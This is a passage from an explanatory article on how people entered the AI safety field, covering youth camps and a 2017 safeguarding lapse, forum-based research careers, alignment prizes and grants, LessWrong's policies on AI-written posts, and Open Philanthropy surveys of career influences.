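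People may also misjudge their younger selves. Someone who was persuaded at 20 might have been bored or put off by the same argument at 16. Rose recognized that respondents might want to seem to have always been sympathetic, or might remember their old views as closer to their present ones, but still took the answers as meaningful evidence for high-school outreach. The answers are better evidence that earlier exposure would have been useful to people who were going to be convinced anyway.

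The 2019 EA Survey included many people with weaker ties to effective altruism. Respondents who rated themselves most engaged had first heard about it at a median age of 22. Average engagement was highest among people who first got involved at 20, and those who started at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23. The survey also missed people who had left the movement altogether, but it gives little reason to think that 16 is a better age for outreach than 20.

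A 16-year-old who becomes convinced that AI safety matters usually has years of study ahead and may lose interest before being able to do useful work, whereas a university student can apply for an internship the next summer. But the 16-year-old can still choose a degree with AI safety in mind.

### Should anyone recruit minors?

Teenagers have less experience to help them judge an adult who says their career could help save the world, and they may also want to please that adult. One critic of high-school outreach thought that good students work hard to make authority figures like them, and could enthusiastically endorse views they didn't really hold. Others worried that students would give up hobbies such as mathematics for fun, do worse in school, or feel cut off from people around them.

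Some of the more convincing doubts about the camps came from people who favoured them. One participant who first went to ESPR at 17 had an "incredibly positive experience" and thought it had greatly increased the good they would do. But they were more uneasy about outreach to school pupils than to university students, because they thought pupils were more impressionable. They also knew others whose experiences had been quite negative. They blamed those experiences more on the rationality teaching than on effective altruism, which the camp hadn't strongly emphasized.

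Zhang responded to the worry about pressure by saying that SPARC held many conversations about effective altruism but did not push students to join. He called exposing them to good ideas a healthier form of mentorship. SPARC's instructors also encouraged students to use what they had learned in any field, including medicine and law. Someone familiar with ESPR similarly said that the program was not trying to maximize the number of students who became effective altruists.

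Another defence was that teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway, so effective altruists might as well offer theirs carefully. This is weaker than it sounds, because families and schools influence children in many small ways over years, whereas a camp like this puts 30 pupils in a country house for ten days with adults who share an unusual view of the future.

SPARC's proposal to the Future of Life Institute also complicates Zhang's answer. SPARC's instructors may never have pressed anyone, but the proposal made AI safety research a "primary consideration" in its career teaching. Students and parents should be able to learn that before students apply. The same problem arose when supporters gave HPMOR to olympiad contestants. A camp has far more influence than a book, so it has more reason to be open about its funders' hopes.

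Like any youth program, these camps also risk leaving minors in the care of the wrong adult. In 2017 CFAR let a man assist at ESPR although many of its staff had found him manipulative and dismissive of ethical norms. He invited an underage student to leave early and go with him to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had already persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff stepped in to stop the trip, but by then the student had decided not to go.

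CFAR later published its own account of these events. It believed no student had been harmed, and the student agreed, but it called the invitation a clear violation of common-sense ethics. CFAR stopped inviting the man to youth programs but did not ban him from its other events. In September 2018 public posts accused him of abusing his partners, and CFAR judged the allegations credible. It then told ESPR's students and their parents. It also parted ways with the employee who had passed on his request and made it easier for staff to object to an invitation or report a concern.

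In *Running an EA outreach project involving high school* (2021), the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team asked anyone planning to teach high-school students to tell it about the project, so that it could offer advice and connect organizers with one another. The team thought such outreach might be very promising. It wanted organizers to reduce the risks, but did not think the risks were normally a reason to delay a project or make it much smaller. Reporting was voluntary, so organizers with something to hide were the least likely to contact the team.

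ESPR now meets minors at the airport, and some of its staff are certified in first aid and crisis intervention. It accepts nobody under 16, though it attributes that rule to the venue. These measures help a teenager who is travelling alone or becomes distressed, but they would not have prevented what happened in 2017, when CFAR's staff let a colleague work at the camp despite having seen warning signs about him.

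## How do self-taught researchers enter the field by writing on forums?

Anyone could submit a post to LessWrong, whereas organizers chose who could attend MIRI's workshops and the camps for teenagers. Some people began research careers by publishing ideas about alignment on LessWrong in their spare time. They had taught themselves alignment, but most had already spent years on another technical subject.

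### From a first post to a first grant

Newcomers usually start by reading, because they need to find out which ideas others have already tried and learn enough of the forum's vocabulary to explain a new one. They then post an idea, and established researchers may comment on it in public, often to point out where it fails. The newcomers reply, revise the idea and post again. After a year or so, anyone can look up what they have written, how they handle criticism and which researchers took them seriously. Funders, mentors and employers can then use this record as evidence of ability in place of a relevant degree.

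*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), a guide by the researcher John Wentworth, explains how writing online can help researchers get funding. Wentworth had received several grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. He summarizes a rough model from Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, in which successful applicants usually had a reference from someone the managers trusted, an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem, or online writing that showed the same thing. Few people could write such an application, and newcomers seldom knew anyone who could vouch for them, so Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on their posts. Once he had published his ideas, applying took him about a day, and he usually got a decision within a month or so.

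Wentworth tells newcomers to decide what the most important problems in alignment are and how they would solve them. He guesses that a large majority of people with clear answers get funded. He also advises them to draw on knowledge that others in the field lack, as he did with systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. A post may get no response, because experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising. They are much more likely to comment if the writer messages them to ask.

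Alignment suited this route because researchers had not agreed on how to describe the problem, let alone on standard methods for solving it. Wentworth argues that researchers in such a field have to spend a lot of time explaining why a question matters and why an approach might work. A blog post gives them more room for that than a conventional paper.

### The Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum so that researchers could talk to one another without reading everything on LessWrong. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the forum had 50 to 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. A newcomer could therefore write on LessWrong, where everything on the Alignment Forum also appears, and hope that a member would promote the post. From August 2021, non-members could also submit work directly. The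 administrators promised to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence.

A funder could tell from a promotion that at least one trusted person thought the post was worth researchers' time. Membership was a stronger signal, because even people who worked on alignment professionally did not automatically qualify. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator lists the expected ways to become a member: writing good comments that members promote, doing alignment work that leads him to recognize the applicant's name, or attending an event whose participants the team wants as members. He had recently approved three or four people while preparing for an event at MIRI's summer fellowship. Meeting the right people therefore helped even those who started by writing in public.

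*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* records a complaint from an academic who had applied three times and could reach the administrators only through a personal contact. The academic had co-written a review of interpretability research but could not answer comments on the forum's post about it. They found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and warned the team against looking like an "old boys' club".

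An administrator apologized and said that a software bug had blocked the replies. He explained that the team invited very few members because their role was closer to curator than author. Almost all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they would not take part in an open forum. This is a reasonable defence of a small membership, but it does not address the academic's main complaint, which was that outsiders could not tell what standard they had to meet, as they could at a university that publishes its degree requirements.

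### The AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize rewarded posts more directly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor, ran it with Paul Christiano, who also funded it. They accepted published technical, philosophical and strategic work, including blog posts.

| Round | Entry period | Entries | Awards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | More than 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
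| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | From 12 people | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) explained in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* that the organizers had planned to give away only $5,000 in the first round, but tripled the amount after seeing the entries. One reader said the prize had spurred them to put some effort into alignment, for reasons other than the money. They took the prize as a sign that "Serious Real Researchers actually want input from random amateur LW readers like me". Scott Garrabrant, who won first prize, said his entry had sat mostly unwritten in his drafts for months, and that finishing it had got him to start writing publicly.

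But most of the money went to people already known in the field. Over the four rounds, 14 people shared $60,000. Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, all of whom MIRI paid for research, received $28,000 of it. The organizers described only three winners as unaffiliated, and those three received $5,000 in total. One of them, Alex Mennen, belonged to the Los Angeles MIRIx group.

Tom Everitt (Australian National University and DeepMind) and Marcus Hutter (Australian National University) won first prize in the second round for a 67-page paper. A commenter on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* saw little point in rewarding work that was already under way. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that he wanted good alignment work to be well paid in general, and that if the prize went only to work it had caused, every winner would have to pretend it had caused theirs.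 That is a good reason not to ask winners about their motives, but it also means we can learn little from a list of winners about how many people the prize brought in.

The organizers closed the AI Alignment Prize in January 2019 because the number of entries kept falling. In the comments on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, one participant suggested that about 30 newcomers had tried early on and given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. An organizer came to think that a contest was the wrong way to attract beginners because they needed small, steady rewards, and proposed a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Mentors were scarce, and one researcher who offered about four hours a week did not know how to tell newcomers.

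### Grants for working alone

The Long-Term Future Fund came closer to what the organizer had in mind, because it could pay someone's living costs for months. It recommended $875,150 for 21 grantees in its April 2019 round. According to Habryka (2019), it awarded $466,000 to 15 grantees that November, including $30,000 to Wentworth. The rounds also funded groups, with $29,000 going to AI Safety Camp and $20,000 to the note-taking company Roam Research in November.

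The fund was much larger by 2022. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, report that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. It accepted 37.4% of all applications, and half of those the managers didn't reject at first glance. That is a high rate for a research funder, though applicants still had to judge themselves ready to apply.

Some grants paid people to learn before they had produced any research. *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* is by a software engineer with a computer science degree from a university ranked around 1,000th in the world. The engineer had three and a half years' experience, including 18 months at Amazon, but almost no knowledge of machine learning.

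Funding for work on the long-term future became tighter at the end of 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) raised its standard enough that it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. By July 2023 it had $992,870 in reserve, about a month's spending. A newcomer who applied with the same forum posts could therefore have received a grant in the spring of 2022 but been rejected a year later.

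### Four careers

Wentworth, Kosoy, Steven Byrnes and Alex Turner all became known partly through their posts, but they started with different training and got funding from different sources.

| Person | Formal training | Forum writing | Funding | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Undergraduate degree, no graduate school | Theory of agency and abstraction | $30,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, then further grants | Independent researcher |
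| Steven Byrnes | Physics | How the brain works and what that implies for AI safety | One-year grant from a donor lottery | Research fellow at Astera, a nonprofit institute |
| Alex Turner | Doctoral student in computer science | How to stop AI causing side effects | Teaching work, plus $10,000 in prizes | Intern at CHAI, later at Google DeepMind |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Mathematics | Mathematical theory of learning agents | Pay from MIRI, plus $11,500 in prizes | MIRI research associate |

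Wentworth worked as a data scientist until late 2018. By then he had written a fair amount on LessWrong and done some research on agency, or what makes something act towards goals. After leaving his job he tried several things before settling on alignment, and his first grant came about a year later. By 2021, aged 29, he expected to make about $90,000 a year. He never went to graduate school, but says his undergraduate courses were a lot like a PhD program's. He had also been to MIRI's summer fellowship, so the fund's managers probably knew more about him than what he had posted.

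Byrnes was a physicist in Boston with a full-time job and children. In March 2019 he decided to make alignment his next long-term internet hobby. At first he hoped only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He gave an introductory talk to one audience and failed to give it to a second. He then blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad, and moved on to different ones.

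Around June 2020, Byrnes began looking for full-time funding because he did not want to move to another city for a job. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected him but told him what his application lacked. Someone passed the application on, and a few months later he received an offer. He announced that Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, was funding a full year of his research through a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, picked at random, decides where it goes. Byrnes was still publishing on LessWrong in 2026, and he has said he could not have entered the field without the two forums.

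Turner's posts are the clearest example of how public comments can improve research. He was a doctoral student working on computational molecule design who spent five to ten hours a week thinking about alignment. His first idea, whitelisting, was to give an AI a list of changes it may cause and penalize it for any others, so that, for example, a robot would not break a vase while crossing a room. Demski commented that the method's most damaging flaw seemed to be "clinginess". An AI penalized for every unlisted change may also try to stop people from making them.

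Turner had thought this problem might take him a summer. He found a way around it after about five hours' work, mostly on a flight, and spent another eight hours writing it up. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave him $2,500 for the two posts and praised the discussion those posts had started. He had developed whitelisting for his application to CHAI, the Berkeley research center, which took him as an intern in 2018. His next method, which penalizes an AI for changing its ability to achieve other goals, won him $7,500 in the prize's last round, and CHAI (2019) announced the award on its website. Even then he had no research funding during the academic year and taught to support himself.

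The contest affected what Kosoy wrote but did not bring her into the field, since she was already working for MIRI when she won her first prize. She usually avoided publishing anything without a substantial theorem, and said that without the prize she would probably have written the essay on her research agenda much later or not at all. The essay explains why she wants to prove mathematical guarantees about how learning agents behave. It won $7,500 in the third round, and the judges found it much easier to follow than earlier writing on the subject.

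These researchers lacked a degree in alignment, but they had years of training in mathematics, physics or computing, so it is misleading to call them "uncredentialed", as people sometimes do. Many people in agent foundations now have similar backgrounds. Dovetail's *Contributors* lists a physicist with a PhD from University College London, a master's student in applied mathematics and two undergraduates. The exception is Alex Altair, the group's leader, who dropped out of college twice. But he had also gone through selective programs, as a fellow at MIRI and a scholar at MATS, before leading one at Dovetail.

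### Who does well on this route

Writing on a forum takes time but no money, and people can do it from anywhere. Byrnes could start without leaving his job, his family or Boston. Readers can also find a mistake within hours, whereas a journal may take months to send reviews. That speed matters most to beginners, who could otherwise spend half a year on an idea that an experienced researcher already knows is wrong.

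The route also favours people who write well. Most of Wentworth's advice on getting a grant is about explaining things, and he warns that even readers with technical backgrounds often skip dense mathematics. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem but writes awkward English may therefore attract fewer comments than someone with a weaker idea and a good example. Clear writing helps in research, but it is only part of the skill a funder wants to judge.

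Newcomers also do better if they know the forum's ideas. Wentworth says many people will be surprised if a researcher in this area hasn't read the Sequences, but doesn't go as far as calling them required reading. The official reading list could mislead people who arrived from elsewhere. One reader who followed it closely in late 2021 began with *Embedded Agency*, because it was listed first, and found it a confusing introduction to alignment.

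Comments are a weak substitute for peer review. The Alignment Forum describes its ratings as a form of peer review, but nobody has to check a proof or repeat an experiment before voting for a post. A high score may mean only that many people found the post interesting. *Review AI Alignment posts* reports that many people in the field wanted more of a review process. The LessWrong team member who wrote it shared that wish but hesitated to set up anything official while researchers disagreed about what good work looked like.

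The careers above are also all successes. People who posted for a year, got no replies and went back to their old jobs rarely write about it. One person who did complain, in *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, had trouble getting an essay published and eventually had their account banned. The moderators may have been right about that essay, but the case shows that open submission does not guarantee an audience. A fair test would follow everyone who posted a first essay on alignment in, say, 2019, and record what they were doing five years later and how they had paid their rent in the meantime. Wentworth went about a year between leaving his job and getting his first grant, which many people could not afford to do.

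### AI-written posts and the volume of submissions

AI has made it much easier to produce an essay that looks like research. LessWrong now tells some rejected writers that it receives "lots of AI essays/papers every day", that it cannot review them all thoroughly, and that most do not argue clearly. One user counted 507 posts on all subjects accepted by the site in February 2026, so newcomers whose posts are accepted still compete with many others for researchers' attention.

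In 2025 LessWrong barred first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. Established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and spent at least a minute per 50 words. The moderators later admitted that they had enforced the policy fairly consistently for new users and very inconsistently for everyone else.

LessWrong replaced these rules in 2026. Writers must now use labelled blocks for any text that an AI wrote or substantially edited. They may still use AI for research, code and light editing. Software rejects posts if too much of the text outside the blocks looks AI-written, and this now applies to established users too. The blocks don't help newcomers much, because moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that consists mostly of them. The EA Forum chose a milder approach in July 2026 and began testing automatic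 labels for posts that its detector identifies as AI-written.

LessWrong's main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its writer believes. If someone asks why the writer is so confident of a claim, "the AI put that in" is a poor answer. This matters even more when a post serves as a credential, since a funder wants to know what the applicant can do. One commenter called writing a "proof-of-work" because a good post used to show that its writer had put in some effort. That is much less certain now. Public discussion may have lost less of its value as evidence of ability than polished prose has, because a writer who does not understand an idea will struggle to defend it against someone like Demski, although AI can help with replies too.

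Neel Nanda objected to the new rules. He often dictates a draft, has an AI turn it into prose and then edits the result, and he thought he would have to label several of his most popular posts as AI-written. The moderators told him that those posts were fine and that their detector had not flagged any of them. But when he suggested that writers could state that they stood behind every word, one moderator replied that he did not trust the "daily deluge of new users" who already said so. Experienced researchers can ask the moderators for an exception and have a reputation to support the request, but the moderators can judge a newcomer only by the post.

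### Grants and jobs in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund announced in 2026 that it would close. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, averaging about $42,000. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head explains that he and the other managers had found other work they considered more valuable, and that many other funders now support AI safety. He adds that grants to individuals were among the more legally complicated for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, and that he had begun to avoid some grants he would have liked to make.

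Individuals without an organization can still apply to Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka started. Its first round was expected to give out $15 million to $25 million from several donors. The managers planned to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through this platform. Habryka's involvement probably helps applicants with a good record on LessWrong. One commenter pointed out that in such a small field, many grants would go to friends and former colleagues of the people awarding them.

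The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to a new Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds, which also takes applications from individuals at any time. It expects most grants to be below $150,000. Its managers think the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and study grants, and most needs new organizations. Someone who wants to spend a year working alone on a difficult problem may therefore find it harder to get a grant there than from the old fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes the Transformative AI Fund as a new fund with a new team, and Giving What We Can will not rely on its earlier evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to judge it.

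It is less clear how much employers still rely on posts. Ryan Kidd, the head of MATS, does not think researchers need a PhD, so other evidence of ability could count. But he describes the field's programs and job market as highly selective. He says MATS accepts about 15% of applicants, and that many of those it rejects are skilled researchers or engineers for whom independent research would be a worse option. Kidd has an obvious interest in presenting programs like his own as valuable, but his reasons are plausible. Beginners often need a mentor to teach them things nobody has written down, and few mentors have time to answer emails from strangers.

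A good post can still help someone get that mentor's attention. But a post alone is less likely to get someone hired than when Wentworth wrote his guide, because employers can now choose among applicants who have both published work and a reference from someone who supervised it.

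## What do surveys show about what brought people into the field?

Wentworth and Turner entered AI safety through rationalist writing, but their careers don't show how many others did. The best figures come from two surveys that Open Philanthropy ran in 2020 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, 11% of respondents named Yudkowsky's writing among the four main influences on their careers, while 25% named a university group. However, Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, and some of those people worked on problems other than AI. The few surveys and interviews that covered only AI safety researchers were small or mostly about other questions.

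### Whom Open Philanthropy asked in 2020

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy sent a questionnaire to 242 people and received 217 replies. It offered each person $200 and told them to expect about two hours' work, though most probably needed closer to three. Because 90% replied, the people who declined cannot have changed the results much, and the choice of whom to invite mattered far more.

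Open Philanthropy asked advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and several other fields to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good. The rough test was whether an adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organization to keep that person in the field. Some advisers worked for organizations that appeared in the questionnaire, and leaders of several of those organizations, including MIRI and CFAR, gave advice on its design.

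This process produced an unusually academic group. Rose reports that 61% had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. About 44% had earned their first degree at one of those universities, compared with roughly 15% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey. A self-taught programmer who had found AI safety on LessWrong and knew nobody connected to Open Philanthropy was unlikely to be invited.

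Open Philanthropy surveyed only people it had first noticed since mid-2017, so it missed many of LessWrong's earliest readers. Some respondents worked on AI safety, but others worked on biosecurity, government policy or building the EA and rationalist communities, and many had not yet settled on a field.

The questions were broad too. Open Philanthropy asked how people had first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", meaning ideas about doing as much good as possible, including work on catastrophic risks and the part of rationalist thinking concerned with improving the world. Someone could therefore name LessWrong without having learned about AI there, and someone who had first read about AI risk in a newspaper might name a philosophy class.

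### How Open Philanthropy measured influence

Open Philanthropy measured influence in four ways. It first asked respondents to think back over their teenage years, their adult lives and the people they had met, and to write down whatever had led them to do more good than a typical sibling or classmate. Respondents then picked the four factors that had mattered most. Next, they rated each item on a list of 34 organizations, texts and meeting places, ten of which were rationalist or close to it. Finally, they chose the three items from the list that had helped them most.

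| Measure | Had respondents seen the list? | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | No | How often an influence appears among people's four choices |
| Mentions | No | How many people bring it up anywhere in their open answers |
| Impact points | Yes | The sum of the ratings people gave it |
| Top influences | Yes | How often it appears among people's three choices from the list |

Impact points use the same scale as the scores for EA groups, from 1 point for slight help to 10 for a lot of help, with matching deductions for hindrance. People could tick more than one answer, and Open Philanthropy averaged the points when they did.

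Suppose four people rate a workshop. One says it helped a lot (+10), one says it helped (+3), and one says it slightly helped (+1). The fourth ticks both "helped" and "slightly hindered", which average to (3 − 1) / 2 = +1. The workshop's score is 10 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 15, and two-thirds of it comes from one person. The data don't show that being helped a lot is worth exactly ten times as much as being slightly helped, and a different scale would give somewhat different rankings.

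Weighting the measures can make a score depend even more on one person. If the first person in the example has a weight of 100 and the others have 20 each, the workshop scores 1,000 + 60 + 20 + 20 = 1,100, and 91% of that comes from the first person. OpenAI did much better on the weighted measures because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. People who had worked in these fields longer also tended to have higher weights, since they had had more time to do something impressive.

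### Yudkowsky, CFAR and LessWrong in the 2020 results

Rose sorted the strongest influences into two tiers. The first included Yudkowsky's writing, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writing of Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. These did well on most measures. CFAR and LessWrong had less consistent results and were in the second tier with OpenAI.

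Respondents gave organizations 60 to 70% of the credit they assigned across the 34 influences, and texts only 20 to 30%. Yudkowsky's writing still did about as well as organizations with staff, offices and annual conferences, even though rationalist influences tended to draw more negative responses than others.

No single influence received more than 10% of the impact points in the survey, and the highest-scoring one received about 40 times as many as the lowest-scoring. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than 100 times as influential as the rest. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one book or program built the field, at least for people who entered between about 2015 and 2018.

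The tiers also depend on how Open Philanthropy separated overlapping influences. It asked respondents to credit Yudkowsky's writing separately from LessWrong, although many had presumably read the Sequences on that site. When someone named AIRCS or MIRI's summer fellowship, it split the credit equally between MIRI and CFAR, as Anna Salamon had recommended. CFAR's place in the second tier is therefore partly due to programs it ran with MIRI, which is in neither tier. A single entry for all rationalist influences would have scored higher than any of its parts, but so would a single entry for everything connected with effective altruism.

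Some rankings depended on very few people. CFAR came fourth among the influences Open Philanthropy tracked on a simple count of top factors, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named it. If half a dozen people had answered differently, CFAR could have moved several places.

### What changed when people saw a list

Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on the measures for which respondents had seen the list, but 13th or 15th on the open questions. It suggested mostly ignoring its own score, because respondents knew who was asking and some may have been crediting it for funding other things on the list. Local EA groups did better on the open questions, where they ranked first or joint first, than on the list measures, where they ranked fourth or seventh.

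Some respondents also gave inconsistent answers. In a sample of 50, about a fifth named an organization, text or meeting place among their top four factors, but when choosing three from the list, they preferred something they had not put among the four.

People choosing from a list may pick organizations they like, because that is easier to judge than whether an organization changed their lives. A list may also remind them of important influences they had forgotten. Open Philanthropy could not tell which effect was stronger, and recommended giving all four measures about equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable for comparing influences with one another, but the open questions are a better guide to how much the rationalist community mattered overall, because respondents could also credit a parent, a friend or their own character. In 2020, about 62% of the 867 top factors were neither a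 tracked influence nor a named person.

### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the main results. The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so. They included employees of AI companies, staff of technical and policy organizations, and promising early-career people. Open Philanthropy asked them to name the four most important influences on their current career path, without giving them a list to choose from. Some people gave answers such as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity".

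| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| LessWrong alone (part of Lightcone's 15) | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
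| MATS | 6 | 2% |

More people named Yudkowsky than any other writer. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the EA movement, came next with 17, and Peter Singer had 14. But more than twice as many people named a university group as named Yudkowsky.

Between 37 and 68 people (11% to 21%) named Yudkowsky, Lightcone, Alexander or ESPR as an influence. The four entries add up to 68 (37 + 15 + 9 + 7), but one person could name several. The number of people would be 37 if everyone who named Lightcone, Alexander or ESPR also named Yudkowsky, and 68 if nobody named more than one of the four. It is probably below 68, since many LessWrong readers have also read Yudkowsky.

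The range depends on what counts as rationalist. Counting Atlas would raise the upper limit to 22%. Another 22 people gave answers that Bergal's team categorized as "broad group", though it is unclear what that covers. If all 22 had meant the rationalist community as a whole, which is unlikely, the upper limit without Atlas would be 27%. Bergal says the team sorted the answers by hand into somewhat subjective categories.

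Neither CFAR nor MIRI appears in the published list, where the least-cited influences were named by five people. CFAR had been in the second tier three years earlier. Its absence is consistent with its AIRCS workshops having stopped in early 2020, since the 2023 answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. That period also makes the survey a poor guide to the influence of MATS, which was only about two years old in 2023.

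A survey respondent who names a program may have worked there rather than attended as a student. Aric Floyd taught at the Atlas Fellowship, where he met Chana Messinger, who later brought him into his current job presenting videos about AI for 80,000 Hours. If he had named Atlas in a survey, he would have been crediting it for a colleague he met while teaching. Some of the six people who named Atlas, or the seven who named ESPR, may have had similar reasons.

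Common influences explain only part of how these people entered the field. The entries in the published list add up to 426 mentions, out of a possible 1,316 if all 329 people had used their four choices. The other two-thirds were left blank or went to influences that few people shared.

### How precise the 2023 figures are

If the 329 people had been a random sample of everyone in the field, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p of n people would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). For Yudkowsky's writing, p is 37/329, or 0.112, so the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.112 × 0.888 / 329), or about 3.4 percentage points. The share in the whole field would plausibly be between 8% and 15%.

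For ESPR's seven mentions, the formula gives 2.1% plus or minus 1.6 points, but it is inaccurate for such small numbers. A better method gives a range of about 1% to 4%. The difference between ESPR's seven mentions and the six for Atlas or MATS is therefore too small to be meaningful. In this sample, 45 more people mentioned university groups than mentioned Yudkowsky's writing, which is too large a gap to put down to chance.

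Open Philanthropy found its respondents in an ad hoc way rather than by random sampling, partly through organizations that work to bring people into these fields. These organizations know the people they have helped, but may never have met someone who read the Sequences at home and then applied for a job.

A survey can misjudge how many people entered the field through rationalist reading if it reaches them at a different rate from everyone else. Suppose a field has 1,000 people, and 200 of them entered mainly through rationalist reading. If a survey reaches 10% of those 200 and 40% of the other 800, only 20 of its 340 respondents will be from the first group, and it will estimate their share at about 6% instead of 20%. Surveying more people in the same way would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't correct this bias. The survey could also overestimate the share if a rationalist organization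 supplied many of the names.

The funder's role may also have affected the answers, since 60% of respondents named at least one organization or program that Bergal's team was funding. The team tries to correct for this when it uses the results, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

### Surveys and interviews of AI safety researchers

Neither Open Philanthropy survey asked specifically what had brought people into AI safety. The results could therefore understate the rationalist community's role in bringing people into that field, because AI has always been one of the community's main interests, whereas people who work on biosecurity may have had less reason to read LessWrong.

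*How to become an AI safety researcher* addresses the question more directly, using interviews with 11 people for Nonlinear, an organization in the effective altruism (EA) community. All 11 knew at least something about EA or the rationalist community, and most were active in one or both. Three said Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours' writing. Many had also attended programs for early-career researchers, such as those at MIRI, CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

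Five of the 11 had read rationalist writing, or at least knew the ideas, before they started working on AI safety. Wentworth knew of the community in college, but it was not his main focus. Ramana Kumar read LessWrong when the site was new. William Saunders read a lot of early rationalist and EA material as a student, spent a year and a half at Google, and then went to MIRI's summer fellowship. He later joined OpenAI's alignment team. Justin Shovelain was reading Yudkowsky on a mailing list around 2003, years before the Sequences, and left a PhD after joining the institute's fellows program.

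The fifth, Turner, read HPMOR in college in 2016, but it was *Superintelligence*, which he read the following year, that convinced him AI safety was a big problem.

Other interviewees had different starting points. Wait But Why convinced Ondrej Bajgar of AI's importance, and Ethan Perez found machine learning through 80,000 Hours. Vael Gates came to CHAI through an interest in computational models of the mind, and learned about effective altruism, the rationalist community and AI safety there. Someone's familiarity with rationalist ideas is therefore not proof that those ideas drew them into the field, because they may have picked them up after arriving.

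Five out of 11 is 45%, well above the range from the 2023 survey. But a random sample this small would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 21% to 72%, and the interviewers did not choose people at random. They also note that they spoke only to people who had succeeded. The five needed only early contact with rationalist ideas to be counted, while people in the 2023 survey had to rank an influence among their top four. The interviews are therefore only weak evidence that the rationalist share is higher among technical researchers than in Open Philanthropy's broader group.

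The most relevant survey, announced on LessWrong, covered where people had first come across AI safety, what they had thought of it then, and which arguments they now found convincing. Its organizers hoped for about 100 replies and intended to publish the results on LessWrong and the EA Forum. They rewrote some questions while people were still answering, which makes the replies harder to compare. One reader closed the form in frustration, partly because they had picked up the subject gradually and could not say when they had first heard of it. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone later offered to privately share a 70-person survey, possibly the same one, on what had "converted" people to taking AI risk seriously.

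AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed more researchers in 2024. About 125 of them answered, along with roughly 250 effective altruists. The company asked about personality, moral values, politics and views on research, but not about what had brought people into the field. Even if it had asked, the answers would have overrepresented the rationalist community, because the company found most respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

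The way a survey is shared can determine its result. AI Safety Support, a group that helped newcomers, ran a survey in 2021. An organizer of the survey estimated from the timing of the replies that half had come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. If the group had asked respondents what first interested them in AI safety, Miles would probably have come out far ahead of Yudkowsky just because he had shared the link.

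More recent surveys cover what happens after people enter. In 2025 MATS asked its alumni where they worked and how the program had helped them, and 123 replied. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on the skills that leaders of AI safety organizations wanted in new staff. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave their views on the dangers of AI and on where money should go.

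| Survey | Who answered | Main subject | Asked what brought people in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217 people in or near work on the long-term future | Effective altruism and related ideas | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 329 people in or near work on catastrophic risks | Influences on careers | Yes |
| Nonlinear interviews | 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers | Careers and skills in AI safety | Yes |
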